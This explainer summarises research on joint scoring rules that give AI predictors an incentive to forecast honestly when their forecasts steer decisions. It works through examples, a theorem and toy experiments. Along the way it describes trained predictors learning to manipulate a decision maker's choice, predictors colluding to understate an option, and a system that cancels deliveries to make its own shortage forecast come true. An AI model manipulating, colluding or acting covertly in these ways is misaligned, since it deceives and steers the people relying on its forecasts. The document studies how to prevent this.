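The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in the share. On average, the penalty equals the squared gap from the drug example, so only a true forecast brings it to zero. The method needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, so it can't score a forecast about a single bank. It also can't distinguish between self-consistent forecasts, since they all have a penalty of zero. With the doctor's two drugs, lying about A now earns the same score as telling the truth.

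### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and pay each one

its own score − the average score of the others.

A change that makes the world easier or harder to predict shifts every predictor's score equally, so it doesn't affect any predictor's reward.

Suppose two predictors advise the doctor, who prescribes the drug with the highest forecast from either predictor. With squared error, each predictor's score is the other's error minus its own.

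| First predictor (A, B) | Second predictor (A, B) | Drug prescribed | Errors | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0.34, 0.25 | −0.09, +0.09 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0.1875, 0.1875 | 0, 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | B | 0.31, 0.1875 | −0.1225, +0.1225 |

If both predictors understate A, the doctor prescribes B and both have low errors, but neither is rewarded for them. Either could gain 0.09 by reporting A truthfully, so the shared understatement doesn't last. Overstating B also fails, because an honest rival gains when the doctor prescribes B.

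Hudson's main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities for every action. It also assumes that the decision maker can rank any two sets of probabilities and judges each action by the most favorable forecast anyone gives for it. The underlying scoring rule must be strictly proper and treat all outcomes alike. Under these conditions, honesty is an equilibrium, so no predictor can gain by misreporting when the others are honest. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would have chosen if they had known the true probabilities, and every predictor reports the true probabilities for that action.

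Forecasts for the other actions may still be false, but if one predictor is very wrong about an action, a rival can gain by persuading the decision maker to take it, which limits the errors. A decision maker who needs all the forecasts to be true could always pick an action on which the predictors disagree, but then even slight errors could lead to a terrible choice. Hudson's more practical suggestion is to choose at random among actions that are good enough, which rewards honest forecasts for each of them without ever requiring a disastrous choice.

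With two predictors, a decision maker whose preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition can also average the forecasts. Averaging can fail with three or more predictors because one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the rest.

Hudson also proves that this form of scoring rule is essentially the only one that gives the same guarantee for any preferences the decision maker might have, provided the rule treats actions, outcomes and predictors alike. Such a rule must compare each predictor with the average of the others in this way, and can differ only by adding an amount that depends on the others' forecasts. Hudson concludes that the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

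The actions have to be described in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the predictor can still influence what they order there. Listing every meal at every restaurant prevents this, and Hudson shows that repeatedly halving the list keeps the search short. A thousand options take about ten comparisons.

### The toy experiments

Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker mostly chose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson deliberately let training account for how forecasts changed the decision maker's choice, which gave the predictors an incentive to manipulate it.

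Predictors trained on their own score became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With jointly scored predictors, both accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

A further experiment started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the choice and compared three ways of retraining them.

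| Retraining method | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the incentive, so that training ignores the effect on the choice | Manipulation declined |
| Joint scoring against an identical copy | About the same as removing the incentive |
| Joint scoring between two slightly different forecasts from one model | Manipulation declined faster and further, and the decision maker did better |

The third method performed statistically significantly better than removing the incentive, but not significantly better than the identical copy. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the decision maker chooses the action the forecasters disagree about. This would explain why an identical copy brought no benefit, since its training updates were almost the same as those from removing the incentive.

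The incentive was easy to remove in the simulation because Hudson had built it in. Joint scoring could be more useful where developers can't find the source of the incentive. Hudson mentions models that search for high-scoring forecasts and models selected by their results. A model trained only on old data might also start using its influence once it has some. The simulation tests none of these cases.

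### Unequal knowledge, collusion and action

The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the predictors have the same information. Suppose one of the doctor's two predictors has no information and always predicts 50%, and the doctor averages the forecasts. The uninformed predictor's squared error is always 0.25, so subtracting it doesn't change the informed predictor's incentives. If the informed predictor is honest, the doctor prescribes A and the payment is zero. If it instead reports 20% for A, the averages are 35% for A and 37.5% for B, so the doctor prescribes B and the informed predictor earns 0.0625 by lying.

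Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, but each has to treat the other's forecast as fixed, even though the other will probably reason the same way. If both expect to give identical answers, every answer scores zero and honesty has no advantage. The predictors in Hudson's third method differed slightly and still became more honest, which is encouraging, but larger differences in knowledge remain an open problem.

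Collusion is less of a threat when predictors care only about their payments. The payments always add up to zero, so two predictors can't both profit from a shared lie, and either can profit by breaking the agreement. However, if both wanted the doctor to prescribe B for some other reason, they could both understate A without reducing their payments.

Joint scoring also fails if a predictor can affect outcomes by means other than its forecasts. For example, a system that forecasts a factory's output and can cancel the factory's deliveries could cause a shortage, forecast it and outscore a rival that didn't know about the cancellations. Joint scoring therefore rewards influence that the rival doesn't foresee. This problem applies to AI agents that can send messages or spend money. It may not apply to a purely predictive model, which can act only through its forecasts.

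### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

Even true forecasts can steer a decision if they leave out relevant details. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to replace old software. The manager values exceeding the target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. When a forecast groups two outcomes together, the manager assumes they are equally likely.

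| Outcomes in the forecast | Expected value of old software | Expected value of new software |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 |
| One kind of success, two kinds of failure | 7.90 | 7.38 |
| Success or failure | 7.40 | 7.75 |

Every forecast here is accurate, but the last one leads the manager to replace software they should have kept, because it omits that most failures of the new software would be major.

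Hudson and colleagues extend joint scoring to the choice of how to group outcomes. One predictor groups the outcomes, and another may split the groups further. Simpler groupings score better, but if a split changes the decision, the first predictor loses more score than it could have gained from simplicity. When both have the same beliefs, the first predictor offers the simplest grouping for which further detail would not change the decision, and the second does not split it. A single predictor can't be given this incentive in general, but one model can play both roles if it has no memory between turns.

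The experiments test whether models pick out relevant information, not whether they avoid steering people toward predictable outcomes. In one, a model learned to show a judge an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge still identified more than 98.5% of the digits. In another, language models chose tests to help a judge decide which of two programs was better. Training reduced the number of tests for six of eight models, and the judge's accuracy fell significantly for only one.
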